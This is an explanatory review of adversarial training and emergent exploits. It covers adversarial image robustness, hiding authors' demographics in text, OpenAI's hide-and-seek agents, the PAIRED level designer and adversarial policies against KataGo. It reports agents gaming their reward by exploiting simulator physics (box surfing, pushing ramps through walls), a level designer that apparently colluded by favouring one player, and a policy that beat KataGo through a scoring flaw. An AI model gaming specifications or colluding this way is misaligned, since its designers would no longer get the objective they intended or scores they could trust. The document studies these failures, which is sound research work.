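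Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced the collapse and saved the network's parameters every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The one early sign Pan found was that the directions of the one-step and multi-step attacks began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the drop. Testing with a weak three-step attack did not detect the collapse, since accuracy under it rose to 86% as robustness disappeared.

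A running average of the parameters stayed robust throughout. Pan therefore combined a one-step method with a safeguard that resets the network to this average whenever accuracy under the ten-step attack drops by more than 8 points. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the safeguard averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Multi-step training with averaged parameters reached 50.49% but took roughly twice as much computation.

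Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also fails for the plain fast gradient sign method, because the averaged parameters eventually collapse too. And it can't help if the ten-step attack doesn't detect the failure, as happened in one run.

Earlier fixes that work on one dataset can fail on another. Pan reports benchmark results in which a method using the penalty on loss-lowering attacks reached 47.4% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, it averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others didn't. Multi-step training reached 17.0% there, or 19.8% with averaged parameters. The best one-step methods, however, now come close to multi-step training and sometimes exceed it.

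### Hiding an author's attributes from an adversary

A company that uses text to make decisions about people may want to keep the text from revealing their race or gender. Word choice can reveal these attributes even after they are deleted from the data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used Twitter messages to study a common adversarial remedy.

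An encoder $h$ turns a message $x$ into a list of numbers. A classifier $c$ uses these numbers for the main task, such as predicting whether the message originally contained a positive or a negative emoji. An adversary uses the same numbers to predict an attribute $z$ of the author. Training adjusts the encoder to make the classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

Gradient reversal makes it possible to train all three together. The technique inserts a special layer $g_\lambda$ between the encoder and the adversary, and all three networks minimise

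$$L\big(c(h(x)),\, y\big) + L\big(\mathrm{adv}(g_\lambda(h(x))),\, z\big),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $y$ the answer to the main task. The layer passes the encoder's numbers to the adversary unchanged. When the gradient flows back, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and the adversary's loss has a gradient of −0.3 with respect to one of the numbers, so that raising the number would help the adversary. The encoder receives +0.3 instead, and gradient descent lowers the number. The adversary's own parameters receive the ordinary gradient, so it keeps trying to improve.

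This objective rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong. Abadi and Andersen avoided that kind of objective because an adversary that is always wrong can flip its answers and become always right. In these experiments, though, the adversary settled near 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, because the researchers had balanced the data.

They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the attribute, much as Abadi and Andersen had retrained their eavesdroppers. After 50 epochs on the emoji task, the original adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, but a new classifier with the same architecture, training data and test data reached 56.0%. On messages not used to train the encoder, a new classifier reached 59.7%. The race labels were estimated from each author's location and words, so they partly measure dialect.

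The table shows the accuracy of newly trained classifiers for all four combinations of task and attribute. The other main task was to predict whether a message mentioned another user.

| Main task | Attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary | Encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
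| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the emoji task, but little of the information about gender and age. The original adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in every case, so it did not reveal these differences.

Elazar and Goldberg then strengthened the adversary. A larger one reduced the leak of gender from 58.5% to 55.4% and the leak of age from 57.3% to 54.3%, although the best size for gender was very different from the best size for age. No larger adversary reduced the leak of race in the emoji task. Raising $\lambda$, which gives the adversary more influence, also helped with gender and age, but at $\lambda = 5$ the emoji classifier learned nothing.

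Training against several adversaries at once, each with different initial parameters, had mixed results. The leak of race rose slightly to 57.4% with two adversaries and fell to 54.8% with five. With ten, the encoder couldn't learn the main task. In a less balanced dataset, where race correlated with the emojis, larger adversaries made the leak worse, and five adversaries reduced it only from 60.6% to 58.6%. No method removed the information completely, and combining methods didn't help.

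### Strategy or overfitting to an opponent

In both experiments, the defence generalised to new data but not to a new adversary. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training data and worse on new data of the same kind. The collapsed image classifiers withstood the one-step attack on new images too, and failed against the multi-step attack even on their training images. For text, Elazar and Goldberg tested for overfitting directly by training new classifiers on 90% of the encoder's own training messages and testing them on the remaining 10%. These classifiers were between 58.1% and 64.3% accurate. Their accuracy would have been about 50% if the encoder had only learned to clean the messages it trained on.

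That could still be a form of overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand one particular attack without making the attack itself weaker. To test whether training had weakened the attack, Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a separate classifier that had never trained against it. This classifier misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images. It misclassified 42.1% of images altered using another ordinary network, but only 35.1% of those altered using an adversarially trained version of that network. Adversarial training had therefore made the attack less harmful, though it still raised the error rate by 13.1 percentage points.

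Pan's measurements cast doubt on whether training favours this solution because it lowers the loss, as calling it a strategy suggests. Along a straight line from the averaged, robust parameters to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the end than at the start, yet 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Pan concludes that the network drifted there because the training loss hardly changes in that direction. This is hard to reconcile with the doubling of one-step accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed, although accuracy and loss can move differently. Pan also studied only one type of network on one dataset, and started the line from averaged parameters instead of those the network had just before the collapse. The degenerate solution exists, but why training reaches it is less clear.

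The text encoder had less opportunity to weaken its adversary, because the adversary had its own parameters and didn't need the encoder's gradient to make predictions. The encoder could only change the information it passed on. Elazar and Goldberg found that when at least nine of ten newly trained classifiers identified race correctly from a message, its distinctive words were rarer than those in messages on which the classifiers disagreed. They suggest that rare words received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group. If they are right, the encoder removed the common clues and left the rare ones, and did not devise a new way to hide them.

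The researchers reset the adversary's parameters at regular intervals during training, but this brought no improvement over their other methods. This is some evidence against another possible explanation for the leak, that the adversary had become stuck on the wrong clues. The researchers did not test whether the clues that revealed race changed during training, which would help show whether the encoder had moved the information or never removed it.

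## Hide-and-seek agents that exploited the physics of their world

Hide-and-seek agents act in a simulated physical world, whereas the adversaries in the earlier experiments only read, judged or altered data. A strategy can therefore depend on anything that works in that world, even if the designers didn't know about it. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play the game and observed six strategies appear one after another. The researchers expected the first four. The fifth depended on a flaw in how the simulated agents move, and the sixth was a defence against the fifth.

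### A reward for visibility and nothing else

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, turn, grab an object just in front of them, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each agent receives the position, speed and size of whatever is in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, along with distances from 30 range sensors, but it receives no images.

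A game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns reward. After that, the reward depends on whether any seeker can see any hider:

$$r_{\text{hiders}} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if every hider is hidden} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{seekers}} = -\,r_{\text{hiders}}.$$

All members of a team receive the same reward. Agents earn nothing for touching boxes or ramps, so they learn to use them only if this helps them hide or seek. The game is zero-sum, apart from a penalty of 10 for an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square.

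The agents trained by self-play, sharing one set of parameters but each acting on its own observations. Agents with separate parameters also developed all six strategies, but they needed more episodes. A separate network, used only in training, estimated future reward from the full state of the world, including objects the agent couldn't see. When the researchers hid those objects from this network too, the agents never got past the third strategy with the same amount of computation.

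### How each strategy created a reason for the next

At first, the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers could no longer win by chasing. After another 75 million episodes, they learned to push a ramp up to a shelter, climb it and jump in.

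The hiders countered this within about 10 million episodes. Before building a shelter, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there. The seekers could still climb a locked ramp, and at around 380 million episodes they learned to bring a box to it. They climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it across the floor to the shelter, a technique the researchers called box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes they weren't using for the shelter before building it. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this defence to 458 million episodes.

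In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks, usually designed by a person, in which each task prepares the learner for the next. Baker and colleagues use the term autocurriculum, from earlier work by Joel Leibo and others at DeepMind, for a curriculum that competing agents produce by changing the problem each of them has to solve. A seeker gains little by dragging a ramp around while the hiders are running in the open, so training does little to reinforce it. Once the hiders build shelters, moving a ramp can turn a loss into a win. By contrast, an agent trained on a fixed task has little left to learn after mastering it.

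The reward is a poor measure of this progress, because one team's improvement can cancel out the other's. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, and three locked 36% more. The researchers tracked the stages by counting the objects the agents moved and locked, but box surfing appeared in these counts only as a slight increase in box movement.

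### The two strategies nobody expected

Baker and colleagues had believed that locking the ramps would be the last strategy. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies had surprised them. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it hadn't known its environment supported some of the strategies.

The agents trained for about 270 million episodes between learning ramp locking and learning box surfing, more than twice as many as they had needed to learn all of the first four strategies. A team that stopped training at 200 million episodes could reasonably have concluded that only four strategies were possible in this environment. A long period without new behaviour is therefore weak evidence that there is none left to find.

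### Why an agent could ride a box

Box surfing works because the simulator moves agents by applying a horizontal force directly to their bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so the force on the agent also moves the box.

Call the force $F$, the masses of agent and box $m$ and $M$, and the friction between the box and the floor $f$. If $F$ is greater than $f$, agent and box accelerate together at

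$$a = \frac{F - f}{m + M}.$$

A person standing on a crate can't move it forward with a steady push. To push themselves forward, they have to push the crate backwards equally hard. The two forces cancel for the pair as a whole, so the crate goes nowhere. The simulator pushes the agent forward without applying the opposite force to anything.

Baker and colleagues count box surfing both as one of the six strategies and as an exploit of small inaccuracies in the design of the environment. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes it as specification gaming. Both descriptions are fair. Shelters, ramps and ramp locking would make sense in a world with ordinary physics, but box surfing would not. Without box surfing, the hiders would have had no need to lock spare boxes, so the evidence for tool use that might carry over to the real world comes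 from the earlier stages.

### Running away for ever, and other faults

Other exploits didn't become stages of their own. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three that OpenAI described alongside box surfing:

- When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running with it for ever, using it as a shield.
- Hiders used faults in how the simulator handles contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, reports that they pushed the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles.
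- Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air.

Agents could run away endlessly without any error in the physics because the designers had left the world unbounded. Running away is a sensible way to avoid being seen. The designers addressed this with the penalty of 10 for leaving the play area, ten times what an agent can gain or lose in a single step of hiding or seeking.

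Pushing a ramp through a wall and locking it at the edge of the play area both keep it from the seekers, but the game was built to allow locking, while solid walls were supposed to stop objects. In a simpler version of the game, with a single room in one corner, both teams lost reward if they took an object outside the environment, which removed the incentive to push ramps out. Ramps couldn't be locked in that version either, and the hiders learned to pull the ramp into their room before blocking the doors with boxes.

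The designers left box surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to defend against it on their own. Baker and colleagues describe no specific fix for the launching trick, but they suggest future research on ways to generate environments without such behaviour.

### A shelter built around the seekers

The most surprising strategy in the paper appeared in a variant of the game in which the seekers had to collect food. Fifty food pellets were scattered across the middle of a walled area, with two seekers, three hiders and seven long boxes. The seekers gained 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost 3. The hiders had the first 100 of 200 steps to prepare, and couldn't move for the last 60. The researchers hoped the hiders would learn to build a large fort around the food.

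The hiders built a small fort around the seekers. During the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, two hiders pushed them into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then brought a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The designers had immobilized the seekers but hadn't prevented other agents from pushing them, so the strategy didn't rely on a fault in the physics.

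In this variant, a penalty also changed and delayed the exploit without preventing it. In the version described above, hiders lost a point for being too close to a wall after the preparation phase, and the trapping strategy took about 70 billion samples (steps of experience) to appear. Without the penalty, it took half as many, and one hider stayed in the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. They took 140 billion samples to learn this, four times as many as with no penalty.

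### What the sequence depended on

With the standard settings, training took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps) to reach ramp locking. Benson reports that the full experiment ran for five days and nearly 500 million games, with around 4,000 in progress at a time.

The agents' progress depended heavily on how much experience went into each parameter update. The standard batch held 64,000 short chunks of play, each ten steps long. Halving it to 32,000 slowed training but required only slightly more episodes. With 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp locking within the OpenAI team's limit on episodes, though they might have with more.

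The sequence also depended on how varied the world was. The table shows how many of the six stages appeared as the researchers simplified the world.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
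| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues interpret this as evidence that randomisation helps. Agents reached all six stages in every setting with random walls and in none without walls. But removing the walls also removes something to build against, so the table doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of useful surroundings. In two of the simplest settings, the hiders never built shelters and instead ran away and carried boxes as shields.

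### Competition compared with curiosity

Researchers can also encourage agents to explore without an opponent by rewarding curiosity. Baker and colleagues tried a simple version that counts an agent's visits to each state and gives more reward for rarely visited ones. When a state was defined only by the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes to new places. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, both the agents and the boxes moved much less. A more advanced method, designed for complex observations, did only slightly better than counting states defined by everything the agents could observe.

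Adding detail to each state greatly increases the number of possible states, and most of the new ones are of no interest, so someone has to tell the curious agent which details matter. Baker and colleagues argue that competition needs less of this guidance, because a behaviour survives only if it helps against an opponent. The reward does work this way, but people still chose a game in which boxes and ramps are useful, and the sequence of strategies became shorter when they removed the walls.

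The measurements are also crude. Baker and colleagues used movement as a stand-in for meaningful interaction, but a hider sitting still in a good shelter hardly moves. Watching the agents gives stronger evidence. Agents trained by competition built recognisable shelters, while those trained by curiosity moved objects around with no apparent purpose.

### Skills that barely transferred

To find out whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, the researchers gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared them with agents trained for curiosity and with untrained networks. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better than both on three tasks:

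- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking four boxes in an order they had to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curious agents at tracking how many boxes had moved behind a wall on each side. In the remaining task, building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games learned slightly more slowly than networks starting from scratch and reached the same final score.

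The researchers also tested copies of the agents saved at each of the six stages. Copies from the last stage did 20% better than copies from the first at locking a box and returning, which suggests that memory or navigation had improved. The stage made little difference for building and placing boxes, where agents that had never used a tool did about as well as experienced builders.

Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were hard to reuse because they were not separate from the rest of what the agents had learned. In Quanta Magazine, Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether the aim of such work is to fit agents to one niche or to produce the general problem-solving of humans and higher animals. The transfer results favour the first description, since the agents learned to build shelters in this game but showed little sign of having learned to build in general.

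### The game repeated with pretrained agents in 2026

In October 2026, *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that had already learned about the world outside the game. The hider and the seeker both used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model. The hider prepared the scene, then handed control to the seeker. Instead of coordinates, each player received first-person images that a neural network generated from the simulator's geometry. The players acted by writing short Python programs.

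Each agent kept a written playbook, initially empty, to carry what it learned from one round of five games to the next. After each round, it reviewed its own programs and images, identified its mistakes and added notes for later rounds. The hider was building shelters with panels by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seeker was using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). In one game, the seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

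The paper's abstract contrasts four rounds of learning with the millions of episodes that conventional reinforcement learning needed, but the body rightly warns against treating the ratio of these figures as a measure of relative efficiency. The 2019 agents started with random parameters and had to learn that boxes block the view. A pretrained model starts with general knowledge of walls, ramps and hiding places, and may have learned about the 2019 experiment itself, which the press covered widely. It still has to turn that knowledge into precise movements using only images, and the run shows that a pretrained agent can do this in a few dozen games.

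The experiment by Chi and colleagues provides less evidence about competition, because the agents already knew what shelters and ramps are for and could have tried them without any pressure from an opponent. Separating the effects of prior knowledge and competition would require a comparison, such as a seeker that practises against a hider that never improves. Chi and colleagues describe a single recorded run and give no success rates for the two strategies. They report nothing like ramp locking or box surfing, so whether pretrained agents would also find the faults in the physics is unknown.

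## A level designer that favoured one of its two players

The hide-and-seek agents trained in worlds where the simulator placed walls and boxes at random. Random placement gives variety, but it rarely produces anything as structured as a maze, and the levels don't get harder as the agent improves. Researchers have therefore trained networks to design the levels. A method called PAIRED rewards the designer for levels on which a second agent does better than the agent in training. When its developers tried it on a robotics task, the designer seems to have widened the gap between the two agents' performance by treating them differently.

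### Why a purely hostile designer fails

Rewarding a level designer whenever the agent fails is the obvious scheme, but it makes walling off the goal the designer's surest strategy. The agent scores the same in an impossible level whatever it does, so it learns nothing, and the designer has no incentive to build anything else.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) to solve this problem. In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm picks values that suit the agent's current ability.

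PAIRED relies on regret, a measure from decision theory. Write $U^\theta(\pi)$ for the return (total reward over an episode) that an agent with policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$. Its regret is the gap between that return and the best return any policy could earn there. The aim is to find the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi^*} U^\theta(\pi^*) - U^\theta(\pi)\Big].$$

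An impossible level has a regret of zero, because the best policy fails there too.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with two policies and two levels. The first policy earns 0 in both levels. The second earns 100 in one level and −1 in the other. Hostile training optimises only the worst return, so it selects the first policy. Minimising regret selects the second, because its regret is never more than 1, while the first has a regret of 100 in the level where 100 was possible.

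### Two players and an estimate of regret

Nobody knows the best policy for a newly built level, so PAIRED uses a second agent as a stand-in. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train. The antagonist attempts the same levels, and the level designer, which Dennis and colleagues call the adversary, receives the difference between their returns as its reward:

$$\text{regret} \approx U^\theta(\pi^A) - U^\theta(\pi^P),$$

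where $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy and $\pi^P$ the protagonist's. In practice, each agent attempts a level several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average, which reduces noise.

In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal after $M$ of $T$ allowed steps earned $1 - 0.9M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that takes 28 steps earns about 0.9, and a protagonist that takes 222 earns about 0.2. The adversary's reward is the difference, 0.7. If the adversary walls off the goal, it and both agents earn 0.

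The bonus for speed also encourages the adversary to build the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve. Suppose the protagonist fails in a short maze and a long one, and the antagonist solves the short one in 25 steps and the long one in 200. The adversary's reward is 0.91 for the short maze and only 0.28 for the long one. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary gets a higher reward by building longer ones.

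PAIRED depends on cooperation between the adversary and the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues treated those two as a single player and proved that the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret if all three are at equilibrium and the pair's joint strategy is a best response to the protagonist. They also tried versions with no permanent antagonist, which estimated regret by comparing the best agent in a group with the group's average. These versions produced simpler mazes, and their agents did worse in unfamiliar ones.

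### Results in mazes

The adversary built each maze on a grid with 169 free squares. It placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls. The agents saw only a five-by-five patch of squares. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues trained some agents on random levels and others on levels from a purely hostile adversary. They then tested all the agents, without further training, on two difficult mazes designed by people. The table shows how often they reached the goal.

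| Level design during training | "Labyrinth" | "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Purely hostile | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even PAIRED's agents failed more often than they succeeded, and their advantage was limited to hard mazes. Agents from all three methods handled scattered walls well, although those trained with the hostile method did clearly worse when there were 50 walls.

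PAIRED still needs some solvable levels to start from. In an alternative design, the adversary went through the grid square by square and could fill any number of them. Agents trained this way solved mazes with a shortest path of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the design the researchers kept. The researchers suspected that the untrained adversary was building mostly impossible mazes, which gave it no regret to learn from.

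### Unequal forces on a robot

The adversary finishes building a maze before either agent enters it, so both face the same walls. In a robotics task, the adversary can act while the agent is moving. Dharna and colleagues describe how PAIRED's developers tried this without success, using an adversary that changed the resistance of an agent's joints during an episode.

The adversary appeared to distinguish between the two agents. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist. This increased the difference in their scores, which raised the adversary's reward, but the difference no longer measured skill.

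To see how this defeats the estimate, write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_P$ for the conditions that the antagonist and the protagonist actually face. The difference in their returns then splits into two parts:

$$U^{\theta_A}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta_P}(\pi^P) = \underbrace{U^{\theta_A}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta_P}(\pi^A)}_{\text{favouritism}} + \underbrace{U^{\theta_P}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta_P}(\pi^P)}_{\text{skill}}.$$

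The favouritism part is what the antagonist gains from its easier conditions. The skill part compares the two agents under the protagonist's conditions. In a maze, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_P$ are the same, so the favouritism part is zero. The table continues the maze example with invented scores for two equally skilled robots.

| Situation | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret | Due to favouritism | Due to skill |
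|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same difficult maze | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Same impossible maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal forces on both robots | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak forces on antagonist, strong on protagonist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Weak forces on antagonist, overwhelming on protagonist | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Although the robots are equally skilled, the adversary earns 0.7 for strong, unequal forces, the same as it did for the difficult maze. It earns even more if the protagonist's task is impossible. Favouritism therefore restores the reward for impossible tasks, which PAIRED was designed to remove.

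### How the adversary may have identified the players

The researchers did not establish how the adversary told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues conjecture that once the two agents had learned to move differently, they passed through different states, such as different postures or speeds. The adversary could then have inferred from the current state which agent it was facing, and applied stronger forces in states typical of the protagonist. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise. That would resemble the hidden signal between CycleGAN's generators, which Dharna and colleagues also class as collusion.

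If the conjecture is right, the adversary did not need to be told which agent was playing, because a fixed rule that assigned forces to states would have been enough. The protagonist could escape such a rule by moving exactly as the antagonist did, since it would then meet the same forces. Dennis and colleagues use this possibility to prove that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. But the agents receive no information about each other, so the protagonist would have to discover the antagonist's movements by trial and error, under forces that make learning harder.

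Changing the antagonist's objective might not prevent the problem. In some of the maze experiments, both players trained on their ordinary reward instead of the difference between their scores, which produced more complex behaviour. An antagonist trained this way gains nothing directly from the protagonist's failure, but it still earns more when the forces on it are weak, so it would benefit from being recognisable.

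The account is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. It gives no scores, measured forces or number of runs, and it doesn't name its narrator, though Dharna and colleagues thank Natasha Jaques, one of PAIRED's developers, among the people who submitted anecdotes. The developers could observe the unequal forces directly, but collusion is an interpretation. They could have tested the conjecture by putting both agents in the same state and comparing the forces, which should have matched if the adversary relied only on the current state.

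The 2020 paper reports a successful robotics experiment with a simulated one-legged hopper. The adversary applied extra turning forces to the hopper's joints, but its only input was the time step and both agents received the same forces, so it could not favour either agent. Once a purely hostile adversary reached full strength, it drove the agent's reward to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable. Neither paper mentions whether the developers chose these restrictions because of the collusion.

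### How later methods choose levels

Some later systems kept all three parties. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) uses PAIRED's estimate to design practice websites, and warns that the adversary can't train the protagonist any further if the antagonist stops improving. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) also has two players and a learned designer. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that training the players to imitate each other can improve such systems' performance. Imitation might also make the players harder to tell apart, though Mead and colleagues don't discuss this.

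Another approach is to replace the learning antagonist with the best possible policy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) did this in a test with six tiny levels, each lasting one step, where the best action was known. For larger problems, a method called FARR trains a policy to solve each level whose regret it estimates. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the computation this training requires limits how many levels FARR can evaluate.

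Many methods have only one player, usually called the student, and estimate regret from its own results. They use a value function, a network that predicts the student's future return from its current state. One estimate, MaxMC, subtracts this prediction from the best return the student has earned in the level. A best return of 0.9 and an average prediction of 0.2 again give an estimate of 0.7, without an antagonist. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceed predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting how the environment will change.

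PLR and ACCEL do not train a level designer, so no designer can learn to favour one player. PLR draws levels at random and replays those with high estimated regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes random changes to levels it has stored. Mead and colleagues report that such methods generally outperform learned designers in small environments but struggle in large ones, where random generation rarely produces the most useful levels.

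*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead of regret. A level that the student solves with probability $p$ has a learnability of $p(1-p)$. This is highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time, and zero when the student always or never succeeds. Impossible levels therefore score zero without any comparison between players.

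Mead and colleagues returned to a learned designer but used a single student, so the designer had no second player to favour. Their method, DEGen, builds each part of a level just before the student sees it, so the designer can receive reward throughout the episode instead of only at the end. This designer acts during play, like the adversary in the robotics attempt.

Their regret estimate also has a weakness. It compares the best outcome the value function predicted during an episode with what happened afterwards, so if the value function wrongly predicts a return of 0.9 in an impossible level, the estimate can be high even though the true regret is zero. Mead and colleagues therefore score any level the student has never solved as zero. This removes the reward for impossible levels, but also for solvable ones the student hasn't solved yet.

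It is unclear whether anyone has tested these later methods for collusion. Dharna and colleagues published the details of the robotics attempt only in August 2026, after all of these methods had appeared. Methods with a single student cannot favour one player over another, but the risk remains in systems that keep a learning antagonist and let the designer respond to each player during an episode.

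## Go programs beaten by a weaker opponent trained against them

Self-play can produce surprising moves that turn out to be good. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players suspected that the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched with DeepMind colleagues in London, told Dharna et al. that the colleague narrating the game paused and the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out the program's plan. Players have since accepted the move as reasonable, and Lanctot cites a 2023 paper's finding that human players had improved thanks to the creative moves of superhuman programs.

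KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost almost every game to an opponent that human beginners can beat. That opponent won only because its strategy exploited a flaw in KataGo. Move 37 didn't depend on a weakness peculiar to Lee Sedol, since people now treat it as sound play.

### From wrestlers to Go

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that an agent learns in order to make a particular opponent fail. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such policies against simulated wrestlers that had learned by self-play. The adversaries won by adopting odd postures rather than by wrestling. The victim did much better when the researchers hid the adversary's position from it, so seeing the adversary was causing it to fail.

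These victims played below human level, so they might have been vulnerable because of their limited skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) repeated the attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position, estimates the chance of winning, and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A tree search then uses these outputs to explore continuations. The search is limited to a set number of visits per move, each of which normally adds one position to the tree. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and at a superhuman level beyond 128 visits.

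### Training against a frozen KataGo

The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat it, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The adversary started with random parameters, so it would have lost nearly every game against the full program and learned little. It therefore played early, publicly available versions of KataGo first and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. In the longer of two training runs, it then played the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

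The adversary also needed a different search procedure. At its own turns, it uses the ordinary rule and steps from position $x$ to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result of the continuations explored from $c$, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability the adversary's network gives the move, and $S$ measures how much of the search tree lies beyond a position. The right-hand term favours plausible moves that the search has barely explored, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

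Ordinary search uses the same estimates at the opponent's turns to pick the reply that is worst for the searching player. This makes sense in self-play, where both sides share one network. Wang and colleagues instead sampled the reply from the frozen KataGo's move probabilities. The adversary could then explore lines that a sound opponent would punish but KataGo would not.

This method assumes KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the amount of computation by KataGo's search budget.

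KataGo's own training took an estimated 15,881 days or more of computation on one V100 graphics processor. The shorter run took 20.4 days, or 0.13% of that estimate, and the longer run took 2,223 days, or 14%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the longer run's share at 10%, because it estimates KataGo's training at 21,681 days.

### Winning by passing

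A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which computers can apply without human judgement, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The adversary from the shorter run secured one corner and left stray stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's territory did not count because it touched the stray stones. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search.

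Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them before counting, so KataGo would win easily. Some observers therefore suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned, or was configured, to play like a person.

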